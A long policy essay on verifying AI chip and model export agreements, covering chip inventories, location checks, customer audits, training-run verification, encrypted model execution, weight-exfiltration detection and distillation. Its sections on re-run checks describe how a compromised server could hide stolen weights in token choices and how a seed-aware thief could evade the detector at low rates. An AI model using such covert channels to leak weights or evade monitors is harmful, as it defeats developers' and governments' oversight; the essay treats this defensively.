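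The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for some leading models of 2025. Runs above 10²² need approval and monitoring. Further training of models that existed before the agreement is allowed up to 10²³ operations because nobody can recall weights already published. Every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. Members must register these clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days.

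The authors chose 16 H100s partly because such a cluster, running at half its peak 8-bit speed, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few individuals. The authors expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be difficult to find, so a lower limit would be harder to enforce. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit, and five GB300 processors exceed it when measured by TPP.

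The main objection is that the limit would not stay adequate for long. The paper cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. On that trend, after one year 5 H100s could do what 16 can do now, and after two years 2 could. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods, which governments would have to enforce by monitoring researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The paper calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but considers it necessary here. It also accepts that neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to sign at present. For a more ordinary bargain, the draft is most useful as a source of clauses on registers, transfers and broken chips.

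### A hypothetical agreement

Suppose a country wants 50,000 H100s for a data centre that a local company will run. It also wants its ministries to have hosted access to a leading American model, and it wants the weights of a smaller closed model stored in a domestic data centre so that its hospitals can keep working if the connection abroad fails. The chips have an aggregate TPP of 792 million, almost exactly the Diffusion Rule's ceiling for ordinary buyers in a middle-tier country. At 40 percent of peak speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months, so the agreement needs a clause on large training runs. At the same speed, they would take 14 hours to reach the level at which MIRI's draft bans training.

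The deadlines and quantities below are only illustrations.

| Part | Obligation | Binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | No state body will seize the chips or force the operator to give up control of them. | State |
| Chips | Before the second 25,000 chips ship, a law will make it a crime to export them, or give excluded companies access to them, without a permit. | State |
| Chips | Inspectors on an agreed list will get visas in advance. They may enter any site that holds the chips, or that they have good reason to think holds them, on 24 hours' notice. | State |
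| Chips | The chips will stay at the registered address. The operator will not sell, lease, lend or pledge them without the supplier government's written consent. | Operator |
| Chips | The operator will not provide computing power to excluded companies, to companies they control, or to anyone acting for them. | Operator |
| Chips | The operator will send a list of serial numbers every 90 days, keep broken chips until an inspector watches their destruction, and report a suspected loss within 24 hours. | Operator |
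| Chips | Nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without 60 days' notice to both governments and a safety test before release. The state will make this law, and the operator will refuse jobs that break it. | Both |
| Hosted access | Only the listed ministries will use the model, and only for civilian work. | State |
| Hosted access | No ministry or contractor will collect the model's answers to train a general-purpose model. The state will forbid others to do so by law. | State |
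| Hosted access | When the provider reports serious misuse, the police will investigate and report back within 30 days. | State |
| Hosted access | The operator, which manages the ministries' accounts, will open them only for listed staff and close them when people leave. | Operator |
| Weights | No state body, including the intelligence services, will copy, examine or demand the weights. | State |
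| Weights | The weights will stay on machines used for nothing else, and no copy will leave the site. | Operator |
| Weights | The operator will fine-tune the model only for agreed medical tasks and never to weaken its safeguards. Every new version will fall under the same rules. | Operator |
| Weights | The operator will report a suspected theft to both governments within 12 hours. | Operator |
| Weights | These duties will continue after the agreement ends, until the developer publishes the weights or open models are as capable. | Both |

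In return, the supplier government promises to decide on export licences within 60 days and on requests for consent within 30. It will give 90 days' notice, with reasons, before suspending deliveries or access. If it suspects theft or weapons work, it may suspend them immediately, but the suspension lapses after ten days unless it has shown the partner its evidence. The hospitals may keep running their copy during any suspension. The developer makes matching promises in its contracts with the ministries and the operator.

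The operator's duties should appear both in its contract and in the partner's law, so that a new owner cannot escape them. Hosted access can start on the first day because it is the easiest part of the transfer to withdraw. The chips come in two batches, one before the partner passes the new law and one after. The model weights should come last, perhaps after a year of satisfactory inspections at the data centre, because a breach involving them may be permanent.

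## Checking chips and data centres abroad

The operator in the hypothetical agreement promises to keep its chips at a registered address, deny excluded companies access to them, and refuse very large training runs unless both governments have been notified. A supplier can already check fairly well where the chips are. It can check who the customers are mostly through paperwork, and the methods for checking training runs are still research proposals.

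### Counting the chips

A useful inventory starts with the supplier's records. The manufacturer knows the serial number of each chip it ships, so the supplier government can build its own list and compare it with the operator's reports. If it relied on the operator's list, it would not notice when a chip left off that list went missing. The monthly reports that BIS now requires for American-owned buyers in five countries are not enough for this comparison, because the National Law Review's list of required details does not include serial numbers. An agreement would have to require operators to report them.

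On a site visit, the inspector picks serial numbers from the list and asks to see those chips. Many of them sit under cooling equipment, so the inspector may read the numbers through the data centre's management software instead. The operator controls that software and could make it display false numbers. Newer chips can sign their responses with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and these signatures are much harder to fake.

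BIS already makes site visits, and NVIDIA said in November 2026 that it would continue its own checks at customer sites after delivery. NVIDIA's checks add to the government's, but the company has less reason to scrutinise a large customer.

Inspectors do not need to see every chip. Suppose an operator has secretly sold 200 of its 10,000 chips, or 2 percent. If inspectors choose n chips at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is approximately

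1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ

For 150 chips this is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95 percent. The true figure is very slightly higher, because the formula treats each choice as independent and inspectors would not pick the same chip twice.

The number of chips inspectors have to check depends on the share that is missing, and hardly at all on the size of the site.

| Chips at the site | Chips missing | Random inspections for a 95 percent chance of finding a gap |
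| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 200 (2 percent) | About 150 |
| 10,000 | 20 (0.2 percent) | About 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 (2 percent) | About 150 |
| 100,000 | 200 (0.2 percent) | About 1,500 |

An agreement that sets the target as a percentage would let a large site lose many more chips than a small one before anyone was likely to notice. It is better to decide how many missing chips would matter and calculate the sample size from that.

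The calculation assumes that the list is complete, that the inspectors choose what to check, and that they can tell a real chip from a substitute. It also assumes that the operator cannot borrow chips from another site for the day, so inspectors may need to visit linked sites at the same time.

They also have to choose individual chips rather than whole racks. Counting everything in two racks of 72 would be quicker and would cover 144 chips. But if the 200 missing chips all came from three of the site's 139 racks, and the operator filled those three with old servers, checking two racks at random would reveal the problem only about 4 percent of the time.

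A single missing chip does not prove diversion, because it may be out for repair. Operators should record each removal when it happens, so that they cannot invent a repair after an inspector finds a chip missing.

### Locating chips by signal delay

A supplier can also check a chip's location remotely, by timing how quickly it answers. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

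greatest possible distance = 200 km × (round-trip time − signing time) ÷ 2

with both times in milliseconds. If the signal spends 1 millisecond travelling, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A radio link can be up to half as fast again, so a careful verifier would allow 150 kilometres. The operator can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but it cannot make a distant chip look close. A signal needs over 30 milliseconds to go from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai and back through fibre, so a chip in Shanghai could not pass as one in Malaysia.

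The method is only as precise as its estimate of the signing time, since an error of 1 millisecond moves the limit by 100 kilometres. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but maybe not Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, which lies across a narrow strait and has many of the region's new data centres.

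A smuggler can also disconnect the chip so that it never responds. Honest operators disconnect chips for maintenance too, so the agreement has to set how long a chip may go without responding before the operator must explain or an inspector visits.

### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but the UAE alone might import up to 500,000 a year under the preliminary terms of its 2025 deal.

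The customer installs a small program on its servers that reports what hardware it detects and the hardware's condition. Once a day, or on request, the chips can also sign measurements of their firmware for Nvidia to compare with the expected values. According to Nvidia, this signed check works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The program runs without it on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

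Nvidia's technical description of the tool does not explain how it establishes location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server data and communication delays. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no start date for the compulsory location check, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. The inventory part of the tool is in use, but Nvidia has only announced the compulsory check.

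Congress may soon require something similar by law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to put the act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

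The act is less demanding than the label "chip-tracking law" suggests. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply: inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips. Commerce would choose among them. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a sufficient mechanism and gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. ZDNet Korea notes that Commerce could also waive parts of the rules if they would harm American competitiveness. People who spoke to Eastland said the text changed little before December.

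Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. The objection is sound, because the sampling calculation fails if the operator can bring chips back before an inspection. Commerce could fix this in its regulations without a change to the act.

The chip industry objected mainly on technical grounds. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it hard to defend the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for newer chips.

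Buyers may accept location checks if they get faster approvals in return. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, suggested in a letter to the commerce secretary that Malaysia test location checks and that chips equipped for them clear customs sooner. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an American reseller with customers in Malaysia said it would gladly promise to use Nvidia's tool if that helped get orders approved. The reseller also complained that the November 2026 rule added another layer of compliance for customers who had already passed background checks.

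### Checking who uses the chips

An excluded company can use a chip over a network even if the chip never leaves its registered rack. To prevent this, the November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres as well as exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", so know-your-customer checks are already a legal duty.

The operator first confirms the customer's legal identity, then traces its ownership up to people or a company that nobody else controls. A company's financial share can understate its control. If a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a Thai customer, its financial share of the customer is only 36 percent, but it controls the customer because it can outvote the other owners at each step.

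An operator cannot identify a company's real owners alone if local registers do not record them. Cotton proposed that the United States help Malaysia build a system to screen the owners of new data centres. Malaysia also lacks information about chip buyers. Its trade minister has urged Nvidia to name the companies that buy its chips, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A supplier that wants its partner to police re-exports should agree to share the sales records.

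Ownership records show who signed the contract, but to find out who used the chips, an auditor has to compare the contracts with payments and with the scheduling logs, which record which account used which machines. Billed hours, idle time and repair time should add up to the total chip-hours available. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If bills to customers account for 6.5 million, and idle time and repairs for another 0.3 million, then 0.4 million are unexplained. An unrecorded customer would use that many by running about 555 chips all month.

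*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes auditing computing logs as part of a scheme to limit large training runs. Businesses already audit such logs for billing, but no known export agreement gives a foreign government the right to do so. BIS can ask an American exporter for its records, but it can see a Malaysian operator's bank statements only with the operator's consent or the help of Malaysian law.

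These checks are weakest when access is resold. If the operator rents 2,000 chips to a local cloud company, which rents them on to others, the operator's logs list only one customer and match its bills. An agreement can require every reseller to keep the same records, name its own customers and admit the same auditors. It could also forbid a second resale, since each extra layer makes the real user harder to find. Auditors should look for payments from unrelated companies, and for a reseller that claims to have many small customers but whose chips all run one job for weeks.

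Employees may know about a hidden customer long before an auditor does. A bill that passed the Senate in 2026 would pay people who report illegal chip exports between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. It bars employers from retaliating, but this ban may be hard to enforce against a foreign employer, so the partner country needs to protect informants in its own law.

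### Checking for a forbidden training run

A very large training run lasts long enough that inspectors have a chance of noticing it. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the hypothetical agreement requires notification. In the simplest check, the operator declares each large job, including the customer, the number of chips, the running time and the purpose, and the inspector adds up the operations.

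Power and network measurements can test whether the declarations are plausible. An H100 uses about 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that, so 10,000 of them need about 14 megawatts. An operator that declares 5,000 chips at a site drawing 14 megawatts would need to explain the difference. Training tends to keep thousands of chips busy together, exchanging large amounts of data every few seconds, whereas chips running a finished model for users work in smaller groups, and demand rises and falls during the day.

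These patterns are becoming less reliable. Developers now do much of their training by having a model generate many answers and rewarding the good ones, and generating those answers looks much like serving customers. An operator could also add fake work to hide a pattern. Data centres already measure power and traffic for their own purposes, but using the measurements to enforce a limit on training is only a proposal.

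Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a stronger method, in which each chip would occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including its data, code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared run produced them. They would then repeat parts of that run to check whether the results matched.

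Repeating a small part of the training is enough, for the same reason that inspectors need to see only some of the chips. Suppose 50,000 chips trained a model for 60 days, and the developer divides the training record into 60,000 segments of about 86 seconds. If 2 percent of the segments are false, repeating 150 random ones will reveal at least one false segment about 95 percent of the time. Repeating them would take 3.6 hours on the original cluster, or about 15 days on 500 chips that the inspectors trust.

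The inspectors would also have to check what the run started from. Otherwise the developer could split a forbidden run in two and present the second half as a new, smaller run. Each run should therefore start either from random numbers that the inspectors can reproduce or from a model that the developer has already declared.

Checking a declared run by repeating it has two technical difficulties. First, large clusters do not always add numbers in the same order, so repeating an honestly declared run can give slightly different results, and an operator could try to hide cheating within the margin inspectors allow. Second, repeating a declared run proves only that it happened. To rule out undeclared runs, inspectors must account for all the chips' time, which again raises the problem of trusting the operator's logs. No commercial chip is known to keep the fingerprints Shavit described.

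Later studies combine several methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six partly independent approaches, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. It warns that many of the technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and would reduce inspections once tamper-resistant features could distinguish training from ordinary use. Al Ramiah and colleagues go beyond checking by proposing chips that block computation beyond a set amount, though they concede that not all of these hardware changes are ready.

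In an agreement signed now, a supplier can realistically ask for declarations, power readings and preserved training records. It could also set a date for reviewing the stronger methods.

### What an inspector must not see

Checking computation requires access to information that partners have good reason to protect. An inspector who repeats part of a training run could learn the developer's methods, copy its data or take the weights. The data might be patients' records at a hospital's data centre or state secrets at a ministry's. The partner will also suspect that a supplier's inspectors work for its intelligence services or pass what they see to a competitor.

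Counting chips reveals much less about an operator's work than inspecting the files the chips are processing, because the inspector needs only serial numbers and a cryptographically signed response from each chip. The operator can cover screens and escort the inspector, as long as the inspector chooses which racks to open.

Nvidia's tool collects more than a location check requires, including how heavily customers use their chips and how much power the chips draw. Nvidia says the tool cannot change customers' settings, and it has published the code so that customers can see what the tool sends. A partner country could still ask for a version that sends only identity and location to the supplier and everything else to the partner's own regulator.

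For training runs, the developer can publish fingerprints of its records in advance. The fingerprints do not reveal the contents, but they stop the developer from changing the records later without being detected. Inspectors then choose which segments of the run to repeat. They can do this on a computer in the partner country that has no outside connection and shows them only a pass or a fail. Nuclear experts have developed a similar method, called an information barrier, for confirming that an object is a warhead without revealing its design.

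Both sides have to trust that computer. The partner may fear that it leaks secrets, and the supplier may fear that the partner has rigged it to report a pass. One solution is to build several identical machines and let each side take some of them apart. Neither side knows beforehand which machine they will use for the inspection, so tampering with any of them is risky. This is practical for a few large developers, but too expensive to do for every cloud customer.

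### How many inspectors there are

In the mid-2020s BIS had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. One officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The officers and teams visiting from the United States together made somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year on goods of every kind, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

Several thousand data centres operate outside the United States. Most hold few advanced AI chips, and no public register shows how many hold a large number. If there were 300 such sites, visiting each twice a year would take 600 checks, about half the number BIS did for all goods combined. Checking a random sample of 150 chips, auditing customer accounts and reviewing training records would also take much longer than a typical visit.

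In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration asked to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 positions, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. It is unclear how many of the new staff would work abroad.

Outsiders also don't know how often BIS checks AI chips. In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked for the results of all end-use checks on AI chips and servers in Asia, including any that Commerce had cancelled, according to RedState's *House Foreign Affairs Is Pulling on a Thread* (2026). If a partner's access to chips depends on good inspection results, the agreement should require both governments to keep a shared record of every visit.

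Because it has so few officers, a supplier should use remote checks to decide where to send them. Thousands of chips could send digitally signed responses each day, leaving officers free to visit sites where chips have stopped responding, along with a few sites chosen at random so that no operator can rule out a visit. The partner's own officials can make more of the routine visits. American officers could then repeat some of those visits without warning to see whether they get the same results.

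## Checking model weights and model access

An inspector who suspects that an operator has sold a chip can check whether it is missing from the rack. But copying a model leaves the original file unchanged, so an inspector cannot determine from it how many copies exist. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but computations leave no physical traces on a chip, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*.

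Nuclear inspectors can time their visits by a state's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second data-centre link can move in about 13 minutes. No schedule of visits would catch a theft that fast, so the checks have to run continuously, and the best ones prevent copying instead of detecting it.

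A supplier will want to know whether anyone has copied the model's weights, who uses the model, whether anyone uses it for prohibited work, and whether anyone is training a competing model on its outputs. If the provider hosts the model, it guards the weights itself and needs the partner's commitments only on users and uses. If the weights are stored in the partner's data centre, it needs commitments on all four points.

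### Running a model that the host cannot read

The strongest protection for weights abroad is never to give the host a readable copy. In encrypted execution, which the industry calls confidential computing, the developer sends the weights in encrypted form and only an approved chip can decrypt them. The chip first has to identify itself and its software through remote attestation:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and records the matching public key.
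2. When the server starts, the chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The developer sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number and the fingerprint.
4. The developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the fingerprint against the software it approved. The random number rules out an old report that someone has saved and sent again.
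5. If everything matches, the developer sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can read.
6. The chip shuts the rest of the server out of its memory, decrypts the weights there, runs the model, and encrypts the answers before they leave.

If an operator altered the software to save the weights to a disk, the fingerprint would change and the developer would withhold the key.

Current chips do this only in part. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for developers that want to keep out the most capable states, lists several gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and software checks depend on a protected area of the server's main processor, which the AI chip does not control. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. The draft mentions two possible remedies: a research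 design in which the main processor no longer has to be trusted, and a rule that chips run only bundles of operations checked in advance.

The most serious gap for an export agreement is that chipmakers do not claim to protect against physical attacks. A developer can post guards around its servers at home, but guards in a partner country answer to the host government, whose engineers could work on a chip for months. New hardware protections take years to develop, so an agreement signed now has to work with existing chips and compensate with inspections and tamper-evident seals.

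Encrypted execution also lets the supplier disable weights that are already abroad, because the developer can refuse to send the key the next time a server restarts. A partner that asked for local weights so that its hospitals could keep working during a cut-off will not like this. The two sides could agree on keys that last for a fixed period, such as 90 days, or keep the keys in a sealed device in the partner country that neither government can disable alone. Longer-lasting keys would protect the hospitals better, but they would also give a thief more time to exploit them.

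### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who gains access to readable model weights must still transfer a very large file out of the systems that hold them. When Anthropic activated stronger security for its models in May 2025, it included preliminary limits on how fast data could leave those systems. The limits were among more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, which implies that they were not yet that low.

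Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even when an attacker controls the software. They add that the method assumes a model much larger than the data that must leave. A popular service can easily break that assumption. Suppose the one-trillion-parameter model runs at a site that sends out 20 gigabytes (GB) of answers a day, or about 10 million answers of 2,000 bytes each. The site sends out as much data as the whole model contains in

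1,000 GB ÷ 20 GB a day = 50 days.

A limit set just high enough for normal business would therefore let a thief send out the whole model in under two months, or in 25 days if the thief first quantized the weights to half a byte each. Using all the outgoing traffic would turn every answer into gibberish, which users would notice, but a thief who used a tenth of it could still send out the quantized weights in 250 days. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have classed this site as risky because the site sends data at nearly four times the rate that triggered the rule's stricter terms.

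Operators can reduce the amount of data that leaves the protected area. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing it before the text is sent out. If reasoning makes up 80 percent of the text, a theft that would have taken 50 days would take 250. Investigators would have longer to notice it, but somebody would still have to check what the remaining data contains.

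### Comparing answers with a trusted re-run

Stolen data can be hidden in a language model's ordinary answers. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at many points several tokens would do equally well. A compromised server could pick "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The answers would read normally, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect them and reassemble the data.

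*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a check against this. A model's choice among plausible tokens looks random, but the server computes it from a starting number called a seed. Another computer with the same model, question and seed should choose the same tokens. In the scheme, the service logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server re-runs a secret random sample and compares the results. Re-running takes less computing time than producing the answers, because the trusted server has the full text and can check all the tokens in parallel.

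Honest re-runs do not match perfectly, because of the same small rounding differences that complicate repeating a training run. In the paper's experiments, about 2 percent of tokens could differ between honest runs. The trusted server therefore estimates how likely an honest run was to produce each token and flags the improbable ones. A thief can avoid detection only by hiding data in the tokens that also vary between honest runs.

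Rinberg and colleagues calculated that for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the check would leave a thief less than 0.5 percent of the channel. A theft would therefore take at least 200 times as long. The 50 days in the example above would become about 27 years, and the model would have lost its value long before then.

That figure is less certain because the tests covered only models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the one in the example. The paper also gives two different limits for the false-positive rate, 10⁻² in the abstract and 10⁻² percent in the introduction. The site in the example sends out about 5 billion tokens a day, at four bytes each. If it re-ran 1 percent of them and the rates apply per token, the abstract's limit would allow up to 500,000 false flags a day and the introduction's limit up to 5,000.

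Rinberg and colleagues also left open how to combine flags over time, and a follow-up shows that this choice matters a lot. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried sounding an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method rates as dangerous. Against a thief who did not know the seed, this rule missed every simulated attack and raised an alarm on all the honest traffic. It missed the attacks because the thief used only tokens that the model ranked highly, which are never rated as dangerous. The false alarms came from rounding errors, which occasionally produced low-ranked tokens in honest traffic.

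Their own test adds up weak evidence across many answers. They calibrated it on trusted traffic to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, as long as the traffic and equipment don't change. In every trial, it caught the thief who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed could do better by changing tokens only where two candidates were almost tied. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, such a thief sent about 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without setting off the alarm.

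At the example site, 0.03 bits per token comes to about 19 megabytes a day, so a thief would need more than 140 years to send 1 TB. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that a leak rate this low could delay bulk theft but would not protect small secrets. A thief could send an encryption key or a batch of patient records in a day.

The method suits a developer guarding its own servers better than a supplier checking a partner's servers abroad. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the trusted server is honest, that nobody tampers with the logs or predicts the sample, and that the thief has no other way to take the weights, such as stealing a disk. A foreign operator could violate any of these assumptions, so the supplier would have to run the trusted server itself. It could do so at home, where it would receive a sample of the partner's questions, or in a sealed room at the partner's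 site, where it would have a second copy of the weights to protect.

### RAND's five security levels

Hiding data in answers is only one way to steal a model. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues found 38 distinct kinds of attack in their research for the RAND Corporation, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive was one of the researchers. A supplier cannot test a site against each kind, so it also needs a general rating of the site's security. The 2024 RAND report provides a scale for this, which ranks sites by the attackers they could probably stop.

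| Level | Attackers that the site could probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Most of those powers' top-priority operations |

Leading developers mostly describe their security measures without claiming a RAND security level. Anthropic designed its 2025 protections against sophisticated non-state attackers, which is closest to SL3. OpenAI announced better weight protection and encryption for its more capable models in August 2026. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy names SL4, but the policy does so in a recommendation to the industry.

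Outside estimates are a little more specific. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, judged that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but warned that this was "not publicly stated anywhere". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, put the laboratories at roughly SL3. If both are right, American developers cannot yet reliably protect their own facilities from leading states, and a supplier can hardly expect better security from an operator abroad.

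The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It is designed to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, so it bans every outside connection to the network that holds the model. A site that serves hospitals over the internet could not comply, so a supplier that required this standard would rule out the service it had agreed to support.

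The draft also leaves open whether a company can vet its staff well enough without government help. At a site in a partner country, the government helping with the vetting might itself try to steal the model. A supplier can reasonably require an independent assessment at SL3 and encrypted execution, but it should keep in its own country any model whose theft by a state would be intolerable.

### Who is using the model

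With hosted access, the provider can see which account sent a question but not who typed it. It may not know the person's nationality, which is why Anthropic had to switch two models off for everyone in June 2026. An agreement can have the provider confirm that an account belongs to a listed ministry and the ministry confirm who is using it. The ministry can issue physical security keys and close accounts when people leave. The provider can watch for signs that an account is shared, such as activity day and night or in two distant cities within an hour.

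Checks when an account opens are easier to defeat. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts to gain access to its Claude models. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed. The company has since tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the fraudsters had used most.

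Outsiders can gain access to a model even when only a few organisations are approved to use it. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release in April 2026, through access that the company had given to a contractor. The list of permitted users therefore has to cover each ministry's contractors.

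The two sides will also have to agree on who holds the logs. If the provider stores both the questions and the names, a foreign company knows which official asked what, but if the ministry stores everything, the supplier has to trust the ministry's records. The provider could instead log questions under account numbers while the ministry keeps the list of names. If serious misuse were reported, the ministry would have to name the user. The ministry could also send the provider a digital fingerprint of the list each day, which would reveal any later changes without disclosing the names.

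When the model runs in the partner's data centre, the provider has no logs of its own, but the approved software can keep encrypted logs and number the entries so that a deletion leaves a gap. Attestation identifies the software but not the people using it, so an operator could let an excluded company's engineers use a permitted terminal and the logs would look normal. A cheap additional check is to have investigators pose as customers and try to buy access from local resellers.

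### Signs of distillation

Anthropic's report also contains the most detailed figures on distillation that a provider published in 2026. The company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

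These remain allegations, and Fortune (2026) reported them as such. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Anthropic competes with all three and used the report to argue for export controls on chips. But the report gave details that others could dispute, including the claim that request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

The figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which would look ordinary for a programmer. Anthropic therefore had to find patterns across accounts. It describes tens of thousands of similar prompts targeting one narrow ability, and for DeepSeek it also reports shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is valuable training material. To identify the companies, Anthropic compared internet addresses and request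 data and drew on what other firms had seen. It caught the MiniMax campaign while the campaign was still running, and says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic did not publish error rates, and an agreement would need them. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 innocent customers, so only about 8 percent of the flags would be correct. A flag would therefore justify a closer look at an account, but not an accusation against a government. A ministry translating its archive could also send tens of thousands of similar prompts and be flagged, so it should tell the provider about large jobs in advance.

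Small campaigns are harder to spot. DeepSeek's alleged share was under 1 percent of the total, and a distiller could spread a few thousand well-chosen questions over several months. Distillation inside the partner's own data centre is even harder to detect, because none of the traffic passes through the provider. The supplier would then have to rely on logs from the approved software or a cap on the number of answers.

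### What fingerprints in a rival model can prove

The first sign of a breach is sometimes a suspiciously good new model. Experts can check whether someone made it by fine-tuning stolen weights by comparing its weights with the stolen ones. Independently trained models have unrelated weights, so a close match is very strong evidence of copying. Experts need the new model's weights to make the comparison, and the partner country has to agree in advance to hand them over.

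A distilled model shares no weights with the original, so evidence of copying has to come from its behaviour. A provider can put harmless oddities into the answers it sends to a suspicious account, such as unusual names in worked examples, and later check whether the rival's model reproduces them. Suppose the provider plants 20 oddities, each with a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in an unrelated model. If these chances are independent, the probability that an unrelated model would show five or more of them is less than 1 in 700,000.

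A match like that would show that the rival had learned from those answers, but not who collected them or whether the partner government knew. A customer might have posted the answers online, where another developer picked them up. Putting different oddities in each account's answers would narrow the search to the account they came from. The lack of a match proves little, since a distiller can use another model to reword every answer before training.

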